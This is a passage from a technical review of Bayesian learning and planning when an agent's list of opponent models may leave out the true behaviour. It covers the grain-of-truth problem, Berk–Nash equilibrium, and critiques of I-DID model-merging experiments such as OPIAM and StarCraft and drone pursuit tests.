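A longer list doesn't avoid the contradiction either. The diversity condition holds for the set of all strategies that remember one round, the set of all that a finite automaton can carry out, and the set of all that a computer program can carry out. A list that already assumes much of the answer does avoid the contradiction. If each player in matching pennies is certain that the other tosses a fair coin, tossing a coin is a best response, and their beliefs are correct if both do so. But neither player considers even a strategy as simple as "always heads".

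Learning is easier in some games. In Kalai and Lehrer's prisoner's dilemma example, each candidate strategy either cooperates until a chosen round and then defects, or cooperates forever. Each also defects forever once anyone else has defected. Defecting is the only sensible reply to a defection, so a player only has to decide when to defect first. The best response to any belief over these candidates is therefore another strategy of the same kind. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar asks for too much, because convergence requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker condition, Norman shows that rational learning of an equilibrium is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

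### Small uncertainties about payoffs

Nachbar's theorem depends on how players choose their lists. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young removed that dependence by making the players slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs. They added a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies before play began, and each player learned only its own payoffs.

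If both players care only about the current round and predict each other correctly, at least one of them must be randomising. If player 1 were certain to show heads, for example, player 2 would predict this and show tails, but player 1 would then predict tails and should show tails too. Every pair of certain actions leads to a similar conflict. A rational player randomises only when its two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If player 1 gets 1.02 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 otherwise, it is indifferent only if it puts the chance that player 2 shows heads at 2 ÷ 4.02, or about 0.4975. After any number of rounds there have been only finitely many possible histories, and so finitely many possible predictions. The payoffs come from a continuous range, so the probability that any prediction ever equals the required value is zero.

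The proof for players who plan ahead is harder, because patient players could follow long conditional strategies without randomising. Foster and Young show that good predictions would still force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, and that the payoffs that allow this have total probability zero. So when the random changes to the payoffs are small enough, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. This holds for any prior and any learning rule based on observed actions. Their preprint describes a serious error in almost every round, but the theorem only shows that the average squared error does not shrink to zero. That fits the weaker wording in the published abstract, "a positive fraction of the time".

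If each player responds to how often the other has played each move in the past, these frequencies approach the equilibrium, even though neither player predicts the next move well. An outside observer could therefore easily miss the failure to predict.

Both impossibility results are about pairs of learners that optimise against each other. If the opponent follows a fixed program, the subject agent can have a grain of truth by including that program among the models it considers. The results matter most when the opponent is also modelling the subject agent.

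### A class that contains its own best responses

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a very large class of behaviours that satisfies the grain of truth condition. The class includes Bayesian agents whose own priors cover that class. The obvious obstacle is that two programs that predict each other by running each other would never finish, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it.

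They replace simulation with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that all the agents can consult. An agent can ask it whether the probability that a given program takes a given action is above some number. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. Allowing random answers prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to show heads than tails, and then does the opposite of the answer. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time, so that the program shows each side half the time.

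The class consists of all strategies that a program with access to this oracle can carry out, including every computable strategy. The programs can be numbered, so a prior can give each one a positive probability. An agent can respond optimally to such a prior by querying the oracle to find which of its actions has the highest expected value. A program with oracle access can therefore carry out the best response, so the best response is also in the class.

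*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the 2016 paper, concludes that the earlier version did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on agents who do not know what game they are playing. Such agents need extra exploration to avoid the trap in the prisoner's dilemma example above. They get it from Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. The 2025 paper proves that ordinary Bayesian players also converge towards equilibrium if they know the game and it is a computable repeated game.

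This does not contradict Nachbar, because the class violates the part of the diversity condition that concerns deterministic variants. The class contains a randomised strategy but no deterministic strategy that always takes an action the randomised one might take. Foster and Young's argument fails here because the construction does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can adjust beliefs so that two actions have exactly equal value.

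The result is of limited use for building a planner. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but it can never determine how close the approximation is. The players must also share the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that this critical assumption is hard to justify for people. If a planner has ten candidate models and no oracle, the true behaviour is probably not among them.

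### Where belief goes when every candidate is wrong

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 what Bayes' rule does in that case. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If p(a) is the true probability of action a and q(a) is the candidate's, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = sum over all actions a of p(a) × ln(p(a) ÷ q(a)).

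A candidate's divergence from the true behaviour is zero if the candidate is exactly right and positive otherwise. It governs learning because each observation multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. On average, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the closer candidate grows each round by the difference between the two divergences. The odds themselves therefore grow exponentially, even if the difference is small and both candidates are poor.

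The closest candidate need not lead to the best plan. In another game of matching pennies, the subject agent tries to match, and the opponent shows heads with probability 0.6. The agent's two candidates put that probability at 0.45 and 0.95. The first candidate's divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.55), or about 0.045.

| Candidate's chance of heads | Divergence from the truth | Best response | Payoff the candidate predicts | Actual average payoff |
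|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.045 | Tails | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.556 | Heads | +0.90 | +0.20 |

The agent comes to believe the 0.45 candidate, so it plays tails and loses 0.2 points a round. It would have gained 0.2 points a round by believing the other candidate, and broken even by tossing a coin.

Learning causes the harm here. With equal belief in the two candidates, the agent predicts heads with probability 0.70 and correctly plays heads. It keeps playing heads as long as its belief in the 0.95 candidate stays above 10%. But each tails multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.45 candidate by 11, while each heads only roughly halves them. After ten typical rounds, with six heads and four tails, the odds are about 165 to 1.

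The two measures rank the candidates differently because they respond to different errors. The divergence heavily penalises the 0.95 candidate for giving only a 5% chance to tails, which comes up 40% of the time. The payoff depends only on whether the agent correctly judges which side is more likely. The 0.45 candidate is much closer to the true probability of 0.6, but it wrongly makes tails the more likely side.

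Adding the true value of 0.6 to the list would solve the problem, but slowly. Its odds against the 0.45 candidate would grow by less than 5% in an average round and reach about 92 to 1 after a hundred typical rounds.

If two candidates are equally close to the opponent's true behaviour, the agent's belief may never settle. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin, and the candidates put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Each heads multiplies the odds on the 0.6 candidate by 1.5, and each tails divides them by 1.5. An ordinary run of 55 heads and 45 tails turns even odds into 58 to 1, and later runs will keep reversing them. At any given moment, the agent is likely to be confident in one candidate, although neither is better than the other.

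### When the agent's actions shape the evidence

Berk's theorem assumes that the agent does not affect the source of its observations. Other agents often react to what the subject agent does, so the evidence depends on its plan, and the plan depends on what it has learned. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes the steady states that this feedback loop can reach. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its belief, and its belief puts probability only on the candidates that fit best. Fit is again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but averaged over the situations that arise in equilibrium. If the agent's plan never leads to a situation, a candidate can be badly wrong about that situation without fitting any worse.

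*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives a version of Berk–Nash equilibrium for a single learner. If the true model is among the candidates, this reduces to the usual equilibrium, in which the learner knows the truth and acts optimally. Under moderate conditions, the learner still ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium when the true model is missing.

This can trap an agent, as in the following example. Two agents try to meet each day at either a park or a station. The subject agent earns 3 points if they meet at the park, 2 if they meet at the station and nothing if they miss each other. With probability 0.8, the other agent goes where the subject agent went the day before. But the subject agent considers only two models, in which the other agent goes to the park with a fixed probability of 0.7 or 0.3 each day, regardless of where the subject agent went before.

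| The subject agent always goes to | Other agent's actual chance of choosing the park | Best-fitting candidate | Best response to it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 80% | 70% park | Park | 2.4 |
| Station | 20% | 30% park | Station | 1.6 |

Both rows are Berk–Nash equilibria. An agent that starts by going to the station sees the other agent go there most days, and the 30% candidate fits this well. Under that candidate, the park is worth 0.9 points a day and the station 1.4, so the agent has no reason to switch. It would earn 50% more if it switched, but no candidate on its list predicts that the other agent would follow.

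The loop can also prevent the agent from settling on one choice. Suppose the other agent instead avoids the place where the subject agent went the day before, again with probability 0.8. If the subject agent keeps going to the park, the evidence favours the 30% candidate, and the station looks better. If it keeps going to the station, the evidence makes the park look better. In equilibrium, the subject agent goes to each place half the time and assigns 25% probability to the 70% candidate, which makes the two places look equally good.

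### When wrong candidates are good enough

Much of this theory is about whether players reach an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues point out that this matters less to someone who controls only one agent and wants it to do well, since a game can have several equilibria with very different payoffs. They ask when the agent's beliefs become correct and when it can complete its task even if they are wrong.

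They call a candidate model a "type". In their setting, each agent receives a type drawn from some distribution at every step, and the task ends when the agents reach a terminal state, such as the exit of a maze. They show that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result also holds in this setting. For types that change at random or are correlated between agents, they prove convergence using modified belief updates.

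For wrong types, they define increasingly strong guarantees that the agent will finish its task, and identify conditions for each. The condition for optimality uses probabilistic bisimulation, a relation from computer science between two random processes. Two processes are bisimilar if their states can be sorted into matching groups so that, from any state in a group, each process has the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. States in the same group can differ in other ways.

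For example, suppose a robot has to pass through a doorway that another robot is blocking. At each step, the other robot stays put with probability 0.5, moves left with probability 0.4 and moves right with probability 0.1. The first robot's only candidate model swaps the probabilities of left and right. If we group the states into "doorway blocked" and "doorway clear", the candidate matches the real process, because the doorway clears with probability 0.5 at each step in both. The robot waits for a clear doorway and then goes through, as it would with the correct model. It performs no worse, even though the candidate's divergence from the truth is 0.416, about nine times that of the 0.45 candidate in matching pennies.

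Albrecht and colleagues write that bisimulation can be verified in practice. But verifying it requires a description of the true behaviour. A designer may have this description when testing an agent, but the agent does not have it when it interacts with an unfamiliar agent.

During play, the agent can test whether its candidates fit the observations at all. Albrecht and colleagues propose an algorithm that combines several statistics of the observed actions and learns how they should be distributed if a candidate is true. In matching pennies, a simple count would be enough. The 0.45 candidate predicts about 45 heads in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 heads would be three standard deviations too many. Bayes' rule would not reveal this misfit, because it only compares the candidate with the even worse alternative of 0.95. But the test can only detect that a model is wrong,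 not whether the error matters for the plan. The doorway candidate would fail just as clearly, since the other robot moves left four times as often as right and the candidate predicts the reverse.

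## Planning experiments with the true model among the candidates

Researchers who merge candidate models usually test the result by simulation. They shorten the list of models, let the subject agent plan with those that remain, and record how much time this saves and how much reward the agent earns. In the main experiments, the other agent follows a behaviour from the original list. The results therefore show how merging affects the subject agent's performance only when the original list includes the other agent's true behaviour.

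### The school bully

In the school simulation by Pynadath and Marsella, the teacher can do nothing, or she can scold or punish the bully, the classmate or the whole class. Her policy assigns one of these seven actions to each of four situations, so there are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies. The situations differ in whether the bully picks on his victim and whether the classmate laughs.

The bully has 66 candidate models of the teacher. Each model gives the three pupils weights that are multiples of 0.1 and sum to one. Steps of 0.01 would give 5,151 candidates. To solve a candidate, the program works out how the pupils would respond to each of the 2,401 policies and picks the policy that suits the teacher best.

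Pynadath and Marsella modelled 66 types of bully, who differ in how much they want power, the classmate's approval and harm to the victim. In the 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher, the teachers chose only 8 of the 2,401 policies. The bully's preferences rule out most of the others. For example, every bully would rather avoid punishment, so a teacher never gains by punishing him only when he leaves the victim alone.

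The table shows how many of the 66 types of bully need a given number of models under each merging rule. Each percentage is the share of expected reward the bully is willing to lose.

| Merging rule | 1 model | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural equivalence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 58 |
| Utility equivalence | 0 | 11 | 8 | 47 | 0 |
| Up to 10% loss | 7 | 45 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
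| Up to 25% loss | 16 | 44 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Up to 50% loss | 29 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 100% loss | 52 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from behavioural to utility equivalence lowers the average number of models needed from 4.9 to 3.5, and accepting a 10% loss lowers it to 2.1. Fourteen types still need two models even if they are willing to lose everything they expected to gain, because planning for the wrong teacher would leave them with a negative reward. The reduction matters because the bully has to choose an action for each model of the teacher, so he has 2⁶⁶ possible policies (about 7 × 10¹⁹) with 66 models, but only 16 with four.

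But the eight policies are those a perfectly rational teacher would choose, and the simulation also assumes that she knows exactly what kind of bully she faces. A real teacher who misjudges who started the trouble might well punish the bully when he did nothing and miss it when he did something, which none of the 66 models predicts. The losses in the table don't cover such a teacher either, because a 10% loss there comes from planning for one listed teacher when facing another.

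### How much time merging saves

Zeng and Doshi timed several planners on the tiger problem. At level 1, the other agent ignores the subject agent, and at level 2 it also models the subject agent. "Selective updating", the approximate form of behavioural merging, solves only a sample of the candidates. "Action merging" also starts from a sample, but groups candidates only by their next action.

| Level | Steps | No merging | Behavioural merging | Selective updating | Action merging |
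|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.8 s | 0.47 s | 0.13 s | 0.42 s |
| 1 | 8 | Out of memory | 10.5 s | 1.27 s | 1.64 s |
| 1 | 14 | Out of memory | 2 h 4 min | 15 min 6 s | 15 min 15 s |
| 2 | 3 | 3 min 24 s | 11 s | 4.6 s | 3.1 s |
| 2 | 10 | Out of memory | 2 h 48 min | 27 min 36 s | 16 min 54 s |

The planners with and without behavioural merging both solve the problem exactly, so in the four-step problem merging produces an equally good plan about twelve times faster. For the two approximate methods, Zeng and Doshi adjusted the settings until the plans were similar in quality. An older method, which clusters candidates with similar beliefs, took 2.1 seconds for four steps and 28 seconds for eight, and ran out of memory at fourteen. In a preliminary test with three agents, behavioural merging cut the time for a five-step problem from 72.6 to 10.5 seconds.

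Zeng and Doshi published these times in 2012, having measured them on a computer with two gigabytes of memory. A modern machine would be much faster, but the time would still grow as steeply with the number of steps. Going from eight steps to fourteen multiplied the time for behavioural merging by about 700.

They also measured rewards. For the exact methods, they averaged 200 runs per data point, with at least 50 initial candidate models. For the approximate methods, they used 50 runs, 100 candidates and a ten-step problem. In every run, they drew the other agent's true model at random according to the subject agent's belief.

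This condition is much stronger than a grain of truth, because the subject agent has the right candidate on its list and also assigns the correct probability to every candidate. Over many runs, an exact planner's average reward must therefore approach the value it calculated in advance. The proof about minimal sets had already shown that behavioural merging does not change that value, so for the exact methods the experiment could only reveal differences in speed.

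The rewards are more informative for the approximate methods, which have no useful general guarantee. In the tiger problem, action merging came within one standard deviation of the exact method's reward as long as solutions were reused only between candidates with very similar beliefs (a distance below 0.1). Zeng and Doshi attribute this to the large ranges of belief that lead to the same behaviour. They found that these ranges shrink as the agent plans further ahead.

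### The drone and the fugitive

Zeng and Doshi's largest test uses a flight simulator. A drone has to find a fugitive on a 3 × 3 grid of sectors before he reaches a safe house. Its sensors indicate with 80% accuracy whether he is north of it, south of it, in the same row or in the same sector. The fugitive does not know his own position, and the planner assumes he is unaware of the drone.

The drone held 30 models of the fugitive, which differed in where he believed he was and fell into 16 behavioural classes. Zeng and Doshi again drew the real fugitive's model from these 30 according to the drone's belief. When the drone positioned itself roughly between the fugitive and the safe house, it caught him in 65% of runs. He escaped in 25%, and the rest ended with neither outcome.

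Zeng and Doshi ran only 20 simulations for each method. Thirteen captures in 20 runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. They also give no capture rate for a drone that plans without candidate models, so it is hard to tell how much the models helped. None of the escapes can be due to a missing model, since the fugitive's true model was always among the candidates. They attribute the one escape they illustrate to an ambiguous sensor reading, which sent the drone the wrong way.

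The pursuit problem revealed a weakness of action merging that did not appear in the tiger problem. When the drone planned six steps ahead, action merging earned about 57% as much reward as selective updating on the small grid, and about 62% as much on a 5 × 5 grid. Both methods used the same settings for sampling candidates, so the difference in how they group candidates probably explains most of the gap. However, action merging was much faster. For eight steps on the larger grid, it took 41.5 minutes, while selective updating took more than 11 hours.

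A fugitive who noticed the drone would presumably try to avoid it, but in all 30 models his movements do not depend on the drone. The capture rate therefore applies to a fugitive who walks towards the safe house as best he can, and it may be much lower for one who dodges.

### Value merging with drones and StarCraft players

Conroy and colleagues tested value equivalence in a similar pursuit on a 5 × 5 grid, where a drone must intercept an intruder drone before the intruder reaches a base. The intercepting drone had 20 models of the intruder, which differed in where the intruder believed it had started. They first solved the problem with exact behavioural merging and had the drone play repeatedly against intruders picked at random from the 20 models. From these games, they learned the intruder's behaviours and the value of the drone's plan against each, merged the behaviours by value, and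 solved the problem again.

Measured by reward over 200 runs, value merging caught up with the exact method and then overtook it as the number of recorded games grew towards 2,000. The paper's explanation is that the exact method spread its belief evenly over all the intruder's distinct behaviours, while value merging concentrated its belief on a few, which made the drone's predictions less random.

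This explanation concerns the drone's belief more than the merging rule. A planner that has the right odds and solves the problem exactly cannot do worse, on average, than another planner with the same information. If the difference was not due to chance, the exact method probably had the wrong odds. For example, if 16 of the 20 models take one route and the other four each take their own, an agent that gives the five behaviours equal weight expects the common route 20% of the time, although it occurs 80% of the time. Proper behavioural merging avoids this mistake because the representative of a class gets the combined probability of its members. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of merging by value, because one method obtained the intruder's behaviours by solving models and the other from recorded games.

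In another test, the drone started with only five of the 20 models and revised its selection every few minutes during play. Conroy and colleagues compared an existing method, which revises the selection using behavioural equivalence, with a version that favours models with a higher expected reward for the drone. The drone received more reward with the second version. The intruder's true model could have been missing from the initial five, but Conroy and colleagues do not report results separately for those cases. Choosing models by expected reward is also risky in a more adversarial game, because the opponent model with the highest expected reward may not be the most accurate.

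Their second domain was StarCraft, a computer game in which players command armies in real time. They collected recordings of matches between people and extracted battles with three units on each side. Each unit sees zero to three enemies and can attack, stand its ground or escape. They turned the recorded play into policy trees and used these as the candidate models.

Value merging shortened the list by a further 20% to 30%, enough to solve a seven-step problem for which behavioural merging ran out of memory. To measure rewards, Conroy and colleagues ran about 100 simulated battles against an opponent that followed a randomly chosen policy from the learned set. Performance became unpredictable when they merged behaviours whose values differed by up to 0.3, a loose tolerance given that the average rewards they plot lie between −0.4 and 1. They blame excessive merging, which left the agent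 unable to predict its opponent accurately.

The opponents in these battles could still use behaviours that merging had removed from the agent's list. Drawing opponents from the unmerged list can therefore reveal misspecification caused by merging, but not behaviours that were missing from the start. The recordings came from people, but the test battles used only simulated opponents, which only repeated patterns that the planner had already extracted. Conroy and colleagues could have made the test harder by learning the candidates from some of the recordings and taking the opponents from the rest.

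### Why a good score can mislead

The matching pennies example from the previous section shows how far such a score can be from the real result. The subject agent has two candidates, which show heads with probability 0.45 and 0.95. In tests against each candidate equally often, the agent earns 0.10 points a round against the first and 0.90 against the second once it has learned which one it faces, for an average of 0.50. Against the real opponent, who shows heads with probability 0.6, the same agent loses 0.20 points a round.

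Improving the list of candidates can lower the agent's score. If the researcher adds the true value of 0.6 and tests against all three candidates equally often, the agent earns 0.20 against the new one and its average falls to 0.40. The average falls even though the agent now does better against the real opponent, because the new candidate is harder to profit from than the old ones were on average. Removing the 0.45 candidate from the original pair would instead raise the score to 0.90.

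Researchers in this field acknowledge the problem. Pan, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Auto-encoder Based Solutions to Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, repeat the 2022 criticism that I-DID research assumes the true behaviour is on the list, and apply it to behavioural and value equivalence. Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improved decisions for unknown behaviours in interactive dynamic influence diagrams*, call unknown behaviour a long-term challenge. The assumption is also common outside I-DIDs. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025), for example, presents a framework in which the agent assumes that each opponent's strategy comes from a given set of policies. Even the 2024 paper, which uses a neural network to generate behaviours missing from the original list, describes picking the other agent's "true" model at random from the candidates in the model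 node.

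## Planning experiments with the true model left out

If a subject agent is planning with candidate models that don't include the other agent's true behaviour, it can try other candidates from a larger collection or generate new ones. Chen, Doshi and Zeng (2015) took the first approach in *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings with Limited Model Spaces*. Their algorithm, OPIAM ("online plan, interact and adapt models"), plans with a shortlist of three to ten candidates from a set of 50 or 100. It assumes the other agent behaves the same way in every game.

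1. The subject agent picks a shortlist at random, gives each candidate on it equal belief, and solves the I-DID.
2. It plays a batch of games with the resulting plan. After each game it updates its belief in the shortlisted candidates by Bayes' rule, and at the end of the batch it averages these beliefs.
3. For each game, it also infers the most probable sequence of actions and observations that the other agent went through.
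4. It adds the unused candidate that best fits these sequences and drops the shortlisted candidate with the lowest average belief.
5. It plans again with the new shortlist, and stops swapping once its beliefs barely change between batches.

Chen and colleagues measure fit by comparing how often each action occurs at each step. Their example uses six three-step games of the tiger problem. In four games, the other agent appears to have listened three times. In another, it listened twice and opened the right door, and in the last, it opened the left door, listened, and opened the left door again. The unused candidate has the same proportion of each action as the three-step tree from the first section.

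| Step and action | Share of the six games | Share of the candidate's tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, listen | 5/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1, open left | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2, listen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, listen | 4/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3, open left | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3, open right | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

The differences add up to 2/3, and OPIAM picks the candidate with the smallest total.

These shares leave out what the other agent heard before it acted. An agent that opens the door away from two growls has the same shares as one that opens the door with the tiger behind it, so OPIAM cannot distinguish them. The shares also count every branch of the tree equally, although some are more likely than others. An agent that follows the three-step tree opens a door at the third step in 74.5% of games, but only half of the tree's branches end with an open door. Even with unlimited games and perfect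 inference, the true model would therefore have a distance of 0.49. A wrong candidate that also opened the left door after one of the two mixed pairs of growls would have a distance of 0.255 and appear to fit better.

The inference in step 3 can also miss behaviour that none of the shortlisted candidates predicts, because the subject agent infers the sequences with its current diagram, which contains only those candidates. If none of them would open a door at the second step, the agent attributes a creak to noise, as in the earlier tiger example, and has no reason to add a candidate that would explain it.

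### Results with and without the true model

Chen and colleagues tested OPIAM on a six-step tiger problem and a four-step drone problem, and compared it with three other planners. The first was the same algorithm with random swaps. The second kept the whole large set, compressed it by approximate behavioural merging and updated its beliefs between games. The third solved the problem exactly but never learned from the games.

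When the large set contained the true model, that model usually reached the shortlist, and the subject agent's belief in it rose, as did the agent's average reward. When the large set did not contain it, rewards in the tiger problem rose less steadily and ended lower, just short of breaking even, but OPIAM still earned significantly more than all three other planners. It also earned more than the exact planner in the drone problem without the true model.

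Chen and colleagues conclude that a combination of wrong candidates can partly make up for the missing true model. That is plausible, but OPIAM had other advantages in two of the comparisons. The exact planner could not learn, and the planner with the compressed set was so slow that it completed fewer rounds in the same time. In an eight-step tiger problem, it needed 65 seconds, while OPIAM needed 11.7. The random-swap version is the fairest comparison because it differs from OPIAM only in how it chooses the replacement.

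The missing models were also similar to the listed ones, since all the candidates were agents that solved the same problem optimally from different initial beliefs. Two such agents often follow the same policy tree, and Chen and colleagues do not report checking whether any listed model shared the missing model's tree. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an opponent that makes mistakes or has different payoffs. The subject agent also would not have detected that the true model was missing, because its beliefs settled in both conditions.

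### What OPIAM's guarantee is worth

OPIAM comes with a two-part guarantee. The first part limits the error in the subject agent's expected reward to

η × R × [(T − 1) × (1 + 3(T − 1) × |Ωᵢ| × |Ωⱼ|) + 1],

where R is the highest reward, T is the number of steps, and |Ωᵢ| and |Ωⱼ| are the numbers of observations available to the subject agent and the other agent. The prediction error η is the sum, over all actions, of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities at the worst step. It can range from 0 to 2.

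In the tiger experiments, with six steps and with six and three observations, the expression in square brackets is 1,356. If R is 10, as in the version described earlier, the limit is 13,560 × η. But an agent can earn at most 60 points in six steps, and it can always keep its loss to 6 points by listening. The error therefore can't exceed 66 points, so the guarantee is informative only if η is below about 0.0049.

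If the probabilities are shares of a policy tree, as in the fit measure, only η = 0 satisfies this requirement. A six-step tree with three observations has 3⁵ = 243 nodes at the last step, and changing the action at just one of them gives an η of 2 ÷ 243, or about 0.0082.

The second part of the guarantee concerns how many games the agent needs to play. Let δ be the distance between the chosen candidate and the inferred sequences, N the number of games and |A| the number of the other agent's actions. Then η is at most δ + ε with a probability of at least

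1 − |A| × T ÷ exp(2 × N × T × (ε ÷ (|A| × T))²).

Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.15 and the probability to 0.9, and report that this requires about 100 games, but their printed formula gives about 6,230 games. One line of their proof defines ε differently, and that definition would give about 173 games. After 100 games, the printed formula guarantees only that η is within about 1.18 of δ, and η can never exceed 2.

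Even with a perfect fit and enough games for an ε of 0.15, the first part would allow an error of 2,034 points. Reducing ε to 0.0049 would take almost six million games.

The guarantee also assumes that the true model is in the large set. Chen and colleagues call the case where it is missing "pathological" and note that more games may not improve the probability then, unless the agent's beliefs still satisfy absolute continuity. Even with the true model in the set, the limit applies to a single round of swapping, and errors can accumulate over several rounds. The case for OPIAM therefore depends on its experiments.

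### Looking for relevant models

An agent can also look for relevant models rather than the true one. A model is relevant if its predictions are informative about what the other agent will do. Researchers proposed this approach in 2010 for interactive influence diagrams, the single-decision counterparts of I-DIDs, and tested it on three repeated games.

A model can be relevant even if its predictions are wrong every time. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, and one candidate model also alternates but is one step out, so it gives 90% probability to the wrong side in every round. A second candidate predicts a fair coin toss. Under Bayes' rule, each round divides the odds on the first candidate by five, so from even odds they fall to about one in ten million after ten rounds. The agent settles on the fair coin model and breaks even.

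But an agent that noticed the first candidate was always wrong could win every round by expecting the opposite of its prediction. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Between a candidate's predictions and the opponent's choices, it is one bit per round for the first candidate, the maximum for a choice between two sides, and zero for the second. However, the pattern may break when the opponent changes its play, and in a long list some candidates will match a short record by chance.

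### Wrong models in a strategy game

Using a wrong model of the opponent can be worse than using none. Goodman and Lucas (2020) measured the difference in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, using a simple real-time strategy game in which two sides move forces among eight to ten connected sites and fight for control of them.

The experiments used six scripted opponents. The "bold" script in the table below attacks when it has three times as many troops as the defender, and never sends reinforcements. The "cautious" script attacks only when it has ten times as many, but it sends reinforcements.

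The experiments combined these scripts with two planners, each limited to 50 simulations per decision. The first, a rolling-horizon planner, makes random changes to a sequence of up to four orders and keeps each change that improves the simulated result. The second, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible orders and runs more simulations on the promising branches. Either planner can use a script to simulate the opponent's moves. Without a model, it simulates an opponent that gives no further orders.

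The table shows the percentage of games each planner won. Goodman and Lucas ran a separate tournament for each type of planner, with 500 games per pairing. The last column covers each planner's results against all seven planners in its tournament, with the result against its own copy counted as 50%.

| Planner | Assumed opponent | Against bold script | Against cautious script | Average against six scripts | Average against seven planners |
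|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling horizon | None | 62.8 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 55.0 |
| Rolling horizon | Bold | 65.4 | 48.0 | 55.9 | 48.1 |
| Rolling horizon | Cautious | 55.0 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 49.9 |
| Tree search | None | 53.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Tree search | Bold | 63.4 | 51.8 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| Tree search | Cautious | 52.2 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Tree search | Another tree search | 54.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 55.9 |

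The right model helped both planners. With the wrong model, the rolling-horizon planner did five to eight percentage points worse than with no model, while tree search did about one point worse in one case and two points better in the other. With 500 games per pairing, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

In a larger test, with 2,000 games for each setting, Goodman and Lucas kept the cautious script as the model and varied the real opponent's threshold for attacking. The rolling-horizon planner benefited from the model only when the opponent waited for odds of at least nine to one. At any lower threshold, it did better by assuming the opponent would do nothing. Tree search almost always did better with a model, even when the model was inaccurate.

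The rolling-horizon planner got its best overall result by assuming that the opponent does nothing, which is also a wrong model and a very crude one. Most of that advantage came from games against other planners, whose behaviour none of the scripts describes. Against the six scripts, assuming that the opponent does nothing was barely better than assuming that it follows the cautious script.

Goodman and Lucas recommend that tree search should model an unknown opponent as another tree search. The table supports this less strongly than the overall average suggests, because seven of the 13 opponents in that tournament were tree searches, so the assumption was often close to the truth. Against the other six, which were scripts, modelling the opponent as a tree search did worse than any other option in the table.

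They suspected that the rolling-horizon planner is more sensitive because it commits to a sequence of orders that depends on the opponent's later moves. But when they shortened its plans to a single order, a wrong model could still be worse than no model, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

### Generating new candidates

OPIAM can only swap in existing candidates. Since 2021, a group that includes Yinghui Pan, Biyang Ma and Yifeng Zeng has developed several ways to generate new ones for I-DIDs. These methods all build new policy trees from known behaviours or recorded play.

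*Modelling other agents through evolutionary behaviours* (Zeng, Ran and colleagues, 2021) uses a genetic algorithm that represents each policy tree as a string of actions. The three-step tiger tree, for instance, becomes "listen, listen, listen, open right, listen, listen, open left". The algorithm combines parts of two strings, occasionally changes a single action at random, and keeps the fittest strings. Fitness is the reward the other agent could expect from following the tree. This depends on the agent's initial belief, which is unknown for a new tree, so the algorithm searches a grid of beliefs and uses the one that gives the highest reward.

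This search favours odd behaviour. A tree's expected reward is the average of its rewards with the tiger on the left and on the right, weighted by the agent's belief, so it is highest when the agent is certain of one side. Suppose a mutation makes the three-step tree open the left door after two growls from the left. If the tiger is certainly on the right, the mutated tree never opens the wrong door and earns 5.2 points on average, while the original tree earns 2.7 whatever the initial belief. The mutated tree therefore ranks higher if the grid of beliefs includes certainty, although an agent that was certain would not waste two steps listening. Some odd candidates may be useful against opponents who make mistakes, but the algorithm has no information about which mistakes are likely.

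*An Evolutionary Framework for Modelling Unknown Behaviours of Other Agents* (2023) extends the approach to several populations that evolve at the same time, guided by prior knowledge of the other agent.

In their 2022 paper on diversifying behaviours, Pan and colleagues build new trees around pieces of old ones. They list every path through the known trees, from the first action to the last, and use Gaussian elimination to select paths that are not linear combinations of each other. The algorithm keeps these paths and fills in the other branches of a new tree, choosing whichever action pays the other agent best under a random initial belief. It adds trees as long as this increases the diversity of the list, which one of their two measures defines as

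the sum over steps t of (different paths of length t + different subtrees of depth t) ÷ |Ω|ᵗ⁻¹,

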